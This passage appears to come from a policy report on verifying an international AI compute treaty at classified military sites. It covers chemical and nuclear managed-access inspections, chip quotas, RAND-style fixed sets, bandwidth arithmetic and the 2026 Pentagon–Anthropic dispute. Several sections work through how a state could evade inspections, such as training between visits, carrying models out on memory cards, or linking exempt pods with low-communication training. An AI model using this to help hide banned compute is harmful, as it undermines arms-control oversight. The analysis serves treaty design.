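Enforcement is the weaker part of the argument. Scher and colleagues say that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and their timetable allows two years to register those near the limit. They expect sales records to help, because even classified programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. These records would show that an army had bought chips, but might not show which base they went to.

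### Whether the danger is great enough

The draft asks states to open secret sites because Scher and colleagues think the alternative could be human extinction. Many experts think this less likely. In a 2023 survey the draft cites, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, while most gave a lower figure. Scher and colleagues reply that even 10% would be intolerable in any other field of public safety. They add that a halt would reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and war, so people who doubt the extinction argument could still support it.

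A 10% risk may justify an agreement without justifying this particular limit. Someone could accept Koopmanschap and Barten's principle but believe that danger begins at 10^27 FLOP. The imaginary country's 10,000 exempt H100s would then need more than three years to exceed the limit, and leaving them unmonitored would look much safer. The two proposals that ban training only above 10^27 FLOP still start licensing at roughly 100 H100s in one case and 1,000 in the other. Progress in training methods is a good reason for such low thresholds. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same 10,000 chips could produce a model equivalent to one trained with 10^27 FLOP today in about six weeks.

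## The case for separate inspection channels at secret sites

An agreement could hold military chips to the same limits as all others but check them in less revealing ways. Article VII, paragraph 5 of the MIRI draft takes this approach. The technical body would choose its methods for each cluster based on how likely the chips are to run AI and how sensitive the site is for national security. At the most sensitive sites, it might rely more on automated monitoring, give foreign inspectors less physical access, and impose stricter security rules on those it sent.

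Scher and colleagues allow this flexibility partly because a military cluster above the 16-chip limit may do work unrelated to AI, whereas a data centre that once trained frontier models could easily do so again and therefore needs close monitoring. Their other reason is political, since armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and lighter methods could persuade them to accept some.

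Supporters of separate channels admit that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if members see it as unfair. Companies would have foreign inspectors in their server rooms, while armies could keep inspectors at a distance. A state with few secret facilities would have to open nearly all of its computing sites, while the United States and China would not. Lighter checks at secret sites would also give every government a reason to classify more of its computing.

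Paragraph 5 also depends on automated methods that are not ready. Until they are, an agency that keeps inspectors out has little to offer in place of inspections, and under paragraph 3 it might have to switch its chips off. Negotiators would therefore need a way to let inspectors into a secret building without revealing its secrets. Chemical and nuclear inspections already have rules for this.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

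Managed access is inspection of a sensitive site under negotiated limits. The best-developed version belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and binds armed forces as well as chemical companies. Under Article IX, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reprints in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" that another member controls. That includes military bases. The procedure, which the same US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site sets out in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, has seven main steps:

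1. The accusing state describes the site and the suspected violation to the treaty's 41-member Executive Council and to the head of its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of its members must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither state in the dispute may vote.
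2. The host state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.
3. The accusing state draws a perimeter around the site. The host can propose another within 24 hours of the inspectors' arrival, but it must enclose the whole of the original. The host has to bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours there, the host's version stands. Meanwhile, the inspectors record vehicles leaving the site and can take air and soil samples just outside it.
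4. The host briefs the team and points out what it considers sensitive and irrelevant. They negotiate where the inspectors may go and what they may do. Access has to begin within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
5. The host can remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether listed substances are present. It can also insist on random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a fixed number or percentage of buildings or rooms to enter.
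6. If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
7. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The final report, which goes to every member state, includes an assessment of how much access the host gave.

Random selective access keeps inspectors out of most of a site, but the host does not know which rooms they will pick. The duty to offer alternatives is just as important, because it prevents a host from ending the discussion by declaring a room secret. The treaty also forbids a host from using its national security rights to conceal a violation. But inspectors cannot force their way in. If the host covers too much, they can only report it, and other governments have to decide whether the host was hiding a weapon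 or an unrelated secret.

The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty itself contains no such right.

### Whether anyone has used it

No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 28 years, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Inspectors have practised the procedure, and the OPCW completed a trial in the United States in 2001. Governments that suspected violations have instead requested other kinds of mission, as in Syria, or only made accusations. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection.

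In the latest case, the United States accused the Sudanese army in July 2026 of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war and demanded immediate, unrestricted access for inspectors, as reported in The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). Sudan denies the accusation. Several countries have also formally requested clarification, according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026). This is a milder procedure under Article IX, which gives the accused state ten days to reply and involves no site visit. In late November the head of the OPCW was still waiting for sufficiently detailed information, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). No government appears to have asked for a challenge inspection.

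The OPCW cannot break the deadlock because its staff have no power to start an investigation, as its head reminded members in a statement (OPCW, 2025). Another government has to make the accusation, and that government may have to reveal how it learned about the site and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) adds that states tend not to use formal challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power.

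The Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence that nearly every government will agree on paper to managed access, even at military sites, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence agency would admit inspectors at a rival's request. Preparation for inspections has also been uneven. As of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, although most of the time limits start when inspectors arrive at that point of entry.

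### The nuclear version and the American exclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, also uses managed access. Its Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that most states have adopted, allows inspectors to look for undeclared nuclear material beyond the usual sites, often with only 24 hours' notice. Baker notes that investigating a suspect site is politically much easier under this protocol than under older agreements, and happens much more often. IAEA staff can request a visit, so no government has to accuse another.

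The host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security requirements, or prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. But the limits on access must still allow the IAEA to give credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende uranium enrichment plant behind panels to protect their design. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted a view of the surrounding pipes and valves instead. Inspectors could tolerate the panels because they could measure the uranium going into the centrifuges and coming out. A data centre takes in electricity and gives off heat whatever its chips are computing, so inspectors who cannot see the computers have much less to measure.

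The American version of the protocol, in force since 2009, has a national security exclusion that lets the United States exempt activities of "direct national security significance", along with the places and information associated with them. The United States alone decides what qualifies, and the exclusion can prevent an inspection visit. For sites that remain covered, it can still ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see during a visit.

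The exclusion does little harm to the nuclear regime, because the United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons and inspectors are not trying to show that it has none. (The right of other states to withdraw submarine fuel from inspection is a more serious gap.) In a compute agreement, however, the United States would be one of the two countries whose compliance mattered most, and the same clause would create a blanket exemption no matter how carefully negotiators had designed the inspections.

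### A classified data centre with 5,000 chips

Suppose an intelligence agency has 5,000 H100s on a military base. They fill five rooms, each with 25 racks of 40 chips. The agency has declared the cluster, but a rival suspects the agency of using it to train a model above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Inspectors would start from a list of a site's hardware. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) adapts the itemised inventories of nuclear material that facilities give the IAEA into a "Hardware Inventory Report". Facilities would confidentially give an inspecting body a list of their chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. She considers the report conceptually sound but hard to introduce soon, because no international body has the power to demand one.

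To check the list, the inspectors might choose 25 of the 125 racks at random. If the agency had secretly installed faster chips in ten racks, they would have about a 90% chance of opening at least one of them. If it had done so in only two racks, the chance would be much lower:

1 − (100/125 × 99/124) ≈ 36%

Random selection is good at exposing a large discrepancy, but it could miss one as small as two racks, which hold 80 chips. Even 80 ordinary H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about five months.

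The next problem is what to cover. The chemical weapons rules allow a host to shroud its computers and log them off, because chemical inspectors seldom need to see them. Here the computers are what the inspectors came to examine, so negotiators would need a new list of permitted covers. It might work like this:

| What inspectors want to know | What the agency covers | What they could ask for instead | What doubt remains |
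|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are | Screens, staff names and labels that identify projects | A count in racks they choose at random | There could be a few extra chips in the other racks |
| Whether the chips are the declared type | Storage drives | A short speed test on some servers, with the drives removed | Other servers may contain faster chips |
| How the chips are connected | Encryption equipment and links to other secret networks | A view of the cables between racks | Staff can change the cables after the visit |
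| What the chips have computed | Models, data and job records | Power records, or a yes-or-no result from an information barrier | Power records do not identify the work, and no such device is ready |

Even a perfect count of the agency's chips would not show that it had done no banned training, because 5,000 H100s at 50% utilisation could reach 10^24 FLOP in 56 hours. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, up to 120 hours could pass between the first notice and the inspectors' entry, which is long enough to complete two banned training runs.

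The agency could then delete the finished model or have someone carry it out. At one byte per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. Under the chemical weapons rules, inspectors can examine some vehicles leaving the site but cannot search the staff. They can also test soil for substances that nerve agents may leave behind as they break down. Overwriting a drive, however, can remove a model completely, and the agency is unlikely to let foreigners examine its drives anyway.

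Managed access would work well for checking that a suspicious building contains no large AI cluster, or that a declared cluster is roughly the declared size. But inspectors would not learn from an 84-hour visit what 5,000 chips did last month, so under a low compute limit they would need monitoring that continued between visits. If the ban began at 10^27 FLOP, the same cluster would need more than six years to break it, and occasional chip counts would be far more reassuring.

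### Who would inspect

The agency may care as much about who enters the building as about what they see. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used inspectors from an international institution in 4.9%. Treaties with more members used international inspectors in 47.4% of cases.

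The rival state's own inspectors have the strongest motive to find a violation, and their government will believe them, but they may also be intelligence officers. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Both teams could do much of their work from outside because missiles are large and have to leave by road or rail. Inspectors at a data centre would need to come much closer to the secrets, because someone can carry a model out on a memory card.

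An international body would be easier for the agency to tolerate, and an accused state would find it harder to dismiss its conclusions as a rival's propaganda. But its staff would still have home countries, and its neutrality could fail, as it did when inspection teams were used for espionage in Iraq. It would also struggle to hire. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, Andersson Sundén and colleagues report, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

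An international inspectorate also depends on money from the governments it inspects. In November 2026, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Its head announced a pause in operational activities in December. The United States had paid only a fifth of its contribution by October, three months after demanding immediate inspections in Sudan. An AI inspectorate would probably rely heavily on funding from Washington and Beijing, and either could weaken it by withholding money without leaving the agreement.

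An agency running a secret site might accept inspectors from a third country if they had security clearances. The United States already shares secrets with close allies, and could vet a small group of foreign engineers before any dispute arose. But Beijing would have little reason to trust a British inspector with an American clearance. Both sides might more readily accept a Swiss or Singaporean engineer, but an agency would still be reluctant to admit someone from outside its country's alliances.

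States could also share control through a joint team. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have run a common agency through which each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear sites, alongside the IAEA. That arrangement grew out of a broader reconciliation between the two countries, and the United States and China have had no such reconciliation.

The chemical weapons rules offer a compromise that may suit secret computing better. No citizen of the accusing or accused state can serve on the inspection team, but the accuser may send an observer if the host agrees. The observer can advise the team and talk to their embassy, but can enter only where the host allows. If the host rejects the proposed observer, the final report records the refusal. The accuser could therefore watch how the inspectors reached their conclusion without handling the equipment.

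Careful selection would achieve little if the rival received everything the inspectors collected. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, challenge inspectors pass the Executive Council only information relevant to the agreement. But the draft also requires the technical body to pass everything, including inspection results, to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. An agency would want any information filtered before it left the agency's building.

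### Challenge inspections in the AI drafts

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but with a faster timetable. The accused state would have five days to answer a concern, half the time the Convention allows. Once the Executive Council called for an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. In 24 hours, 5,000 H100s can perform about 4×10^23 FLOP, less than half of what a banned run needs. Officials from another member state could also search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches would make it harder to smuggle out a model, but could expose the identities of an intelligence agency's staff.

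Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, because a host that could reject names after an inspection is called might use up the whole 24 hours.

The MIRI draft departs most from the chemical weapons rules in how the council votes. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, while the draft's unanimity rule lets the United States or China block one. Article X of another version of the treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a majority of the council approve an inspection, and the inspectors would work for a new international agency. If the council had only two members, however, a majority would still mean both of them.

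Both versions allow at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year. Such quotas protect states from harassment and are common in nuclear treaties. The 1987 missile treaty began with 20 short-notice inspections a year, and New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18. Those limits were workable because building a missile force takes years, so a violation would probably still be there at the next visit.

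Computing can be much quicker. Even if inspectors used all 20 visits on the data centre with 5,000 chips, the average gap between visits would be 18 days, long enough for seven banned training runs. If a country had 200 secret clusters and inspectors chose 20 at random each year, each cluster would have a one-in-ten chance of a visit that year. Good intelligence would improve those odds, but the quota is too small for visits to replace continuous monitoring.

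Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose making continuous monitoring the main check, with visits as a backup. They would also have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another. The need to make such an accusation has kept the chemical weapons procedure unused. At an intelligence agency, though, a sudden burst of computing might mean that a war was about to begin, and an automatic trigger would then send inspectors when admitting them would do the agency the most harm.

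## The case for exempting only hardware too limited to break the rules

A rival may be able to infer when a secret site is busy from any continuous record of its computing, even a power reading. An agreement could do without such records if it exempted only hardware that cannot carry out the banned computation. Inspectors would establish the limits of the chips' capability without needing to know what they were used for.

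Exempting limited hardware works for a cap on training, because the hardware limits the number of operations, but not for a ban on particular uses, since targeting software may run on a single chip. The agency running the site would also have to reveal that the site exists and roughly how much it can compute, although the site's models, data and purpose would stay secret.

The MIRI draft contains most of the tools for such an exemption. Under Article VII, paragraph 4, the technical body could restrict:

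- the bandwidth (data carried per second) and delay of the connections between chips, or between the chips and the rest of the data centre
- the number or rate of operations, or the speed at which chips read their own memory
- the numerical precision of the calculations.

Scher and colleagues intend these restrictions to make monitoring easier, and inspectors would still monitor a cluster that complied with them. The only hardware their draft exempts because of its limits is a cluster no more powerful than 16 H100s.

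### How many chips to exempt

The simplest limit is a quota. By the chip-year figure, an H100 at half its peak speed performs about 3.15×10^22 operations in a year, so the number of chips that could just reach a training ban within a year is:

chips = ban in FLOP ÷ (3.15×10^22)

A cautious negotiator would assume peak speed, which halves the number. The last column below shows how much text the smaller quota could process with a trained 100-billion-parameter model if the chips ran at 10% of their peak speed.

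| Training ban | H100s that reach it in a year at 50% of peak | At 100% of peak | Tokens a day for the smaller quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 16 | 1.4 billion |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 160 | 14 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,200 | 1,600 | 140 billion |

The quota has to cover the whole country if chips at different bases could work together. A hundred bases with 16 H100s each would have 1,600 between them, enough to perform 10^24 operations in about a week.

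A quota also only delays cheating, because a cheater can train for longer than a year. A quota low enough to enforce the MIRI draft's ban could still allow unreported training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires reporting. To keep hardware from reaching that level within a year, the quota would have to be about a third of one H100.

Inspectors could count chips in randomly chosen racks, as under managed access. But they might not have to enter the secret building if they counted and tested the chips before delivery. They would then rely on tracking every other chip from the factory onward to be confident that the agency had received no more. A few dozen smuggled chips would defeat the purpose of a quota of 16 but make little difference to a quota of 1,600.

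### Speed, precision, memory and power

A limit on chip speed would let an agency have more chips. Sixteen H100s do as much arithmetic as 1,600 chips that each run at 1% of an H100's speed, and an army might prefer the slow ones because it could spread them across ships and aircraft. A short test would reveal a chip's speed. But if only software limits that speed, the owner may be able to remove the limit later, so a chip built without the faster circuits gives much better assurance.

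Export officials already sort chips by technical capability. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, began to consider certain sales to China and Macau case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance, which combines speed and precision, below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies even though it does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so a treaty would need a much lower threshold.

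The threshold for exemption would also have to change over time. In a letter to the department, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed a rolling threshold that draws on a yearly intelligence assessment of China's own chips. Officials would define the threshold by four auditable properties: processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of links to other chips.

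Precision limits would suit the supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions or the weather. Those simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, while developers train AI with 16-bit or 8-bit ones. An H100 is about 30 times slower at 64 bits than at 8, so about 470 chips with only its 64-bit circuits would count as 16 H100s. Someone could still train a model at 64 bits, but only very slowly, so a precision limit works by limiting training speed.

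A memory limit restricts the size of the model. Running a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes 140 gigabytes. Training it by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, because the chips also have to store corrections to the parameters and running averages of those corrections. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of fast memory, which is enough to run this model but not to train it this way. An operator could get around the limit by keeping some of the data in slower memory or by training only a small part of the model.

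Memory is easy to check because manufacturers build the fast kind into the same package as the processor. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to stop people from training a dangerous model across many of them. The most common methods for doing this require each cluster to hold a complete copy of the model.

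The power supply can also limit how much computing a site does. An H100 and its cooling need roughly a kilowatt, so a 16-kilowatt supply cannot run many more than 16 chips at full speed. Inspectors could check and seal a circuit breaker outside the secure area, which would cap the power without recording when the agency is busy, as a meter would.

But the agency may have generators inside, and its other computers need electricity too. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per watt. Wasil and colleagues warn that estimates of computation based on energy use may be precise enough to catch only large violations. A power limit therefore works best as a second check on a chip count.

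### RAND's fixed set

All these limits leave an agency with very little computing power if the threshold for banned training is low. A limit on the links between chips could let the agency keep more, perhaps thousands of chips, provided that they could work only in small groups.

Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND introduced this idea, the "fixed set", in a January 2024 working paper about trade rather than arms control. Its subtitle, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from US export controls. The idea has stayed popular in export-control policy. *Conditional export controls on AI chips*, a policy memo from rebuilding.tech, recommends fixed sets and slow external links for chips sold to restricted regions.

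O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain how a fixed set would work:

1. The manufacturer assembles a number of chips into a pod and authorises each chip to connect only to the others in it.
2. Inside the pod, the chips exchange data at full speed. The connection to anything outside is very slow.
3. A protected component in the hardware vouches for the pod's configuration.
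4. The chips test themselves for changes, such as altered software or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip would carry a cryptographic identity, check the identities of other chips before exchanging data, and connect to no more than a permitted number of them. A regulator could raise or lower that number. This is more flexible than a fixed set of chips, but an intelligence agency would be very unlikely to let an outside body change the capacity of its computers during a crisis. A fixed set could run on an isolated network because it needs no outside instructions.

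But its rigidity causes practical problems. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone could securely authorise a replacement. Otherwise, an agency would have to let its pods shrink or send them back to the manufacturer, and a pod that has handled secret data cannot easily leave the building. Cheats might also be able to connect pods by tampering with only a few devices.

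In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a version for chips already in use. Staff would connect pods of these chips through special network equipment, with a physical switch that sets the bandwidth to either about 1 megabit or about 400 gigabits a second. Cameras and occasional random inspections would confirm the switch's position, and a metal enclosure around each pod would block hidden radio links. Inspectors would need no access to code, models or data. At a secret site, the cameras could perhaps point only at the network equipment.

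Their example uses pods of 128 H100s, which is too many for a strict agreement because one pod alone could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about three months. The quota has to determine the size of each pod, and the links between pods have to be slow enough to stop them from combining.

### What a slow link does to a training run

In ordinary training, chips have to exchange updates constantly, often several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. Each pod typically holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. At the end of each step it sends out its gradients, which are proposed corrections to the parameters, and receives the average from all the pods. Scher and Thiergart therefore put the minimum traffic at twice the size of the gradients. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits:

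2 × 70 billion × 16 bits = 2,240 gigabits per step

Moving this much data takes about 90 seconds over a link that carries 25 gigabits a second, a common speed for one server's network connection. It takes 0.7 seconds over the eight fast connections of a typical H100 server, which together carry 3,200 gigabits a second.

A banned run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, in pods of about 16, would take about 595,000 steps, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token and 4 million tokens per step. The calculations alone would take 12 days. Synchronising would add 5 days with the fast links and about 620 days with the slow ones. With the slow links, the chips would sit idle 98% of the time.

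A single pod of 16 chips, working alone, would finish in about two years, so the other 984 chips would save the cheat only three or four months. Larger steps would reduce the number of exchanges, but beyond a certain size they waste computation. If the saving were this small for every method of training, an agency with a thousand exempt chips would be little more dangerous than one with 16.

A pod that only runs a finished model needs far less bandwidth than one used for training. Scher and Thiergart calculated that a pod of 128 chips would need about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction for ordinary training of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. To read text at full speed, it would need about 85 kilobytes a second, some 1.5 million times less. A limit between these two figures would stop ordinary training without slowing text processing.

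### Training that communicates less

Some training methods use much less of that bandwidth because each pod trains by itself for many steps before exchanging results with the others. If the pods in the example synchronised once every 100 steps, the slow links would add 6 days instead of 620. The banned run would then take 18 days, so a limit of 25 gigabits a second would be almost useless.

From experiments up to 2024, mostly with small models, Scher and Thiergart judged that less frequent exchanges and compressed data might together reduce communication by a factor of 10,000. They therefore suggest a limit as low as 1 megabit a second in each direction, a figure they describe as an illustration. In the example, such a link would add about 770 days even after a 10,000-fold saving, so the limit has some margin, though further progress could eliminate it.

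With bandwidth limited to 1 megabit a second, loading Llama 3.1 into a pod would take about 75 days. The proposal would therefore let operators switch to the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheating operator could use that connection to synchronise pods that had trained separately for two days, so inspectors would have to limit how much data passed through it and in which direction.

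More recent work does not settle how serious the problem is. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found it unclear how well low-communication methods could keep up with conventional training at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to enlarge single sites before they try it. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), companies such as Microsoft and Google are building huge, connected data centres. Even if treaty negotiators would prefer otherwise, these companies have commercial reasons to improve distributed training methods.

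*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that fixed sets may offer modest benefits in the near term and then quickly lose their effect. That seems right for generous bandwidth limits but is probably too pessimistic for a limit as strict as 1 megabit per second.

Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict research into distributed training that could let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. This might slow progress, but it cannot withdraw methods researchers have already published. It would also be hard to enforce inside an intelligence agency, which could test new methods on its exempt chips.

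### Reinforcement learning and falling compute needs

Limits on links also depend on training differing from inference, and reinforcement learning has made the two more alike. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. The chips doing this can work separately, and need only send back their results and occasionally receive a new version of the model. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on computers scattered across the internet.

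At Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 17 bits per token, a pod could send out a billion tokens of generated text in under five hours at 1 megabit a second. New versions of the model take much longer to send in, and a copy with 70 billion parameters would take 13 days to arrive. A strict bandwidth limit therefore slows reinforcement learning considerably, but less than it slows conventional training, and regular periods of high-speed connection would remove much of the delay. Negotiators would also have to decide whether generating text counts towards the compute threshold. If it doesn't, most of a large reinforcement learning run might be lawful.

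A quota of chips works against all these methods, because it limits the total number of operations however the chips divide them up. But dangerous models may need fewer operations each year. If training becomes three times as efficient annually, a safe quota of 1,600 chips falls to about 530 after one year and 59 after three. A defence ministry that had built its systems around 1,600 chips would then have to surrender nearly all of them or accept monitoring. Fixed sets would be especially hard to revise, because the manufacturer decides their size before the agency receives them.

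*The Closing Window* offers some ways to respond if people can train dangerous models across permitted clusters. Governments could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, which would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but a competent adversary might disguise them, and a military with private cables would not use a commercial provider. The remaining option is for intelligence agencies to search for violations by their counterparts abroad.

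### Which defence work would fit

Image analysis fits easily within a chip quota. Suppose a satellite picture measures 40,000 by 40,000 pixels, and software searches it in small tiles that each take 2×10^11 operations. One H100 at 10% of its peak speed could search the whole picture in about four seconds, and 16 of them could search more than 300,000 pictures a day.

The strictest link limit would make this impractical. At one byte per pixel, a picture would take three and a half hours to enter a pod at 1 megabit a second, so the pod could receive about seven a day. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for each direction, which would let pictures enter quickly while short reports of what the software found leave slowly. Classified networks already use one-way connections for security. Pods would still be unable to exchange gradients, because each would have to send its own out over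 the slow connection. However, a fast connection into the pod would also deliver new versions of a model quickly, which reinforcement learning needs.

Running a finished language model also fits within the exemption, if demand is moderate. Even the quota of 16 H100s could translate or summarise large numbers of documents. But an agency that used AI agents heavily enough to need a trillion tokens a day would need far more chips than even the quota for a ban at 10^26 FLOP allows. It could have that many only in pods with slow links, and its rivals would have to trust that the links were slow enough.

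An agency could also adapt a model to its own data on a small scale. In a year, 16 H100s at half speed perform about 5×10^23 operations, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on over a trillion tokens. The MIRI draft's duty to report would apply long before that, but inspectors could not enforce it under the exemption.

The exemption would not cover training a large model from scratch on secret data. An agency training its own model at the scale of the largest commercial ones would need thousands of chips with fast links between them, and that hardware could just as easily be used for a banned run.

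## Whether classified AI work can be separated from commercial AI work

Most proposals for handling secret computing depend on telling it apart from commercial computing. How hard that is depends on how governments obtain AI. As far as outsiders can tell, agencies mostly run models that companies have already trained, often ones closely related to those the public uses.

### How American agencies obtain AI

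Companies own much of the hardware used for classified work. Amazon opened a cloud region (a group of data centres run as a unit) for Top Secret work in 2014, under a contract with the CIA, and another for Secret work in 2017. Microsoft, Google and Oracle now sell similar services. Oracle says it operates ten regions for the US government and its customers (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Together, these regions support work ranging from unclassified data to Top Secret and compartmented programmes.

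An exemption for government-owned chips would miss a lot of classified computing that runs on company-owned chips. An exemption for chips used in defence would cover those, but the same company might then have both exempt and monitored chips of the same model from the same order.

The nuclear weapons laboratories have their own supercomputers. El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore, contains about 44,000 AMD processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. Los Alamos has a smaller machine called Venado, with 2,560 Nvidia chips that are each about as fast as an H100. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed in January 2025 to install one of its models on Venado, and Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network later that year. A supercomputer built for physics can therefore start running a commercial language model without a visible change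 to the hardware.

In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Some own data centres, some develop models, Nvidia designs the chips, and several do more than one of these.

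Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters he wanted several suppliers because he thought relying on one model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week. A treaty annex listing the models on secret networks would therefore soon be out of date.

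### Removing one company's models

In 2026 the US government tried to remove Anthropic's Claude models from all its defence work, and the difficulties it had are good evidence of how closely connected military and commercial AI have become. Anthropic's chief executive says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it was the first frontier AI company to have its models on the government's classified networks and at the national laboratories.

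According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and gave the department up to six months to replace Anthropic's models.

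The replacement took longer:

- In March, the department's AI chief expected that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
- In June, Michael said that the move was about two-thirds complete, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.
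- On 10 September he put it at about 90%, with the rest due by the end of the month. He added that all the work on Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform run by the company Palantir, had moved months earlier.
- By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

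People familiar with the department's work told the BBC that Claude was still in use a week before the October announcement, for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). This conflicts with Michael's account, and outsiders cannot verify which is correct.

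The courts have not settled the dispute either. Lin ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

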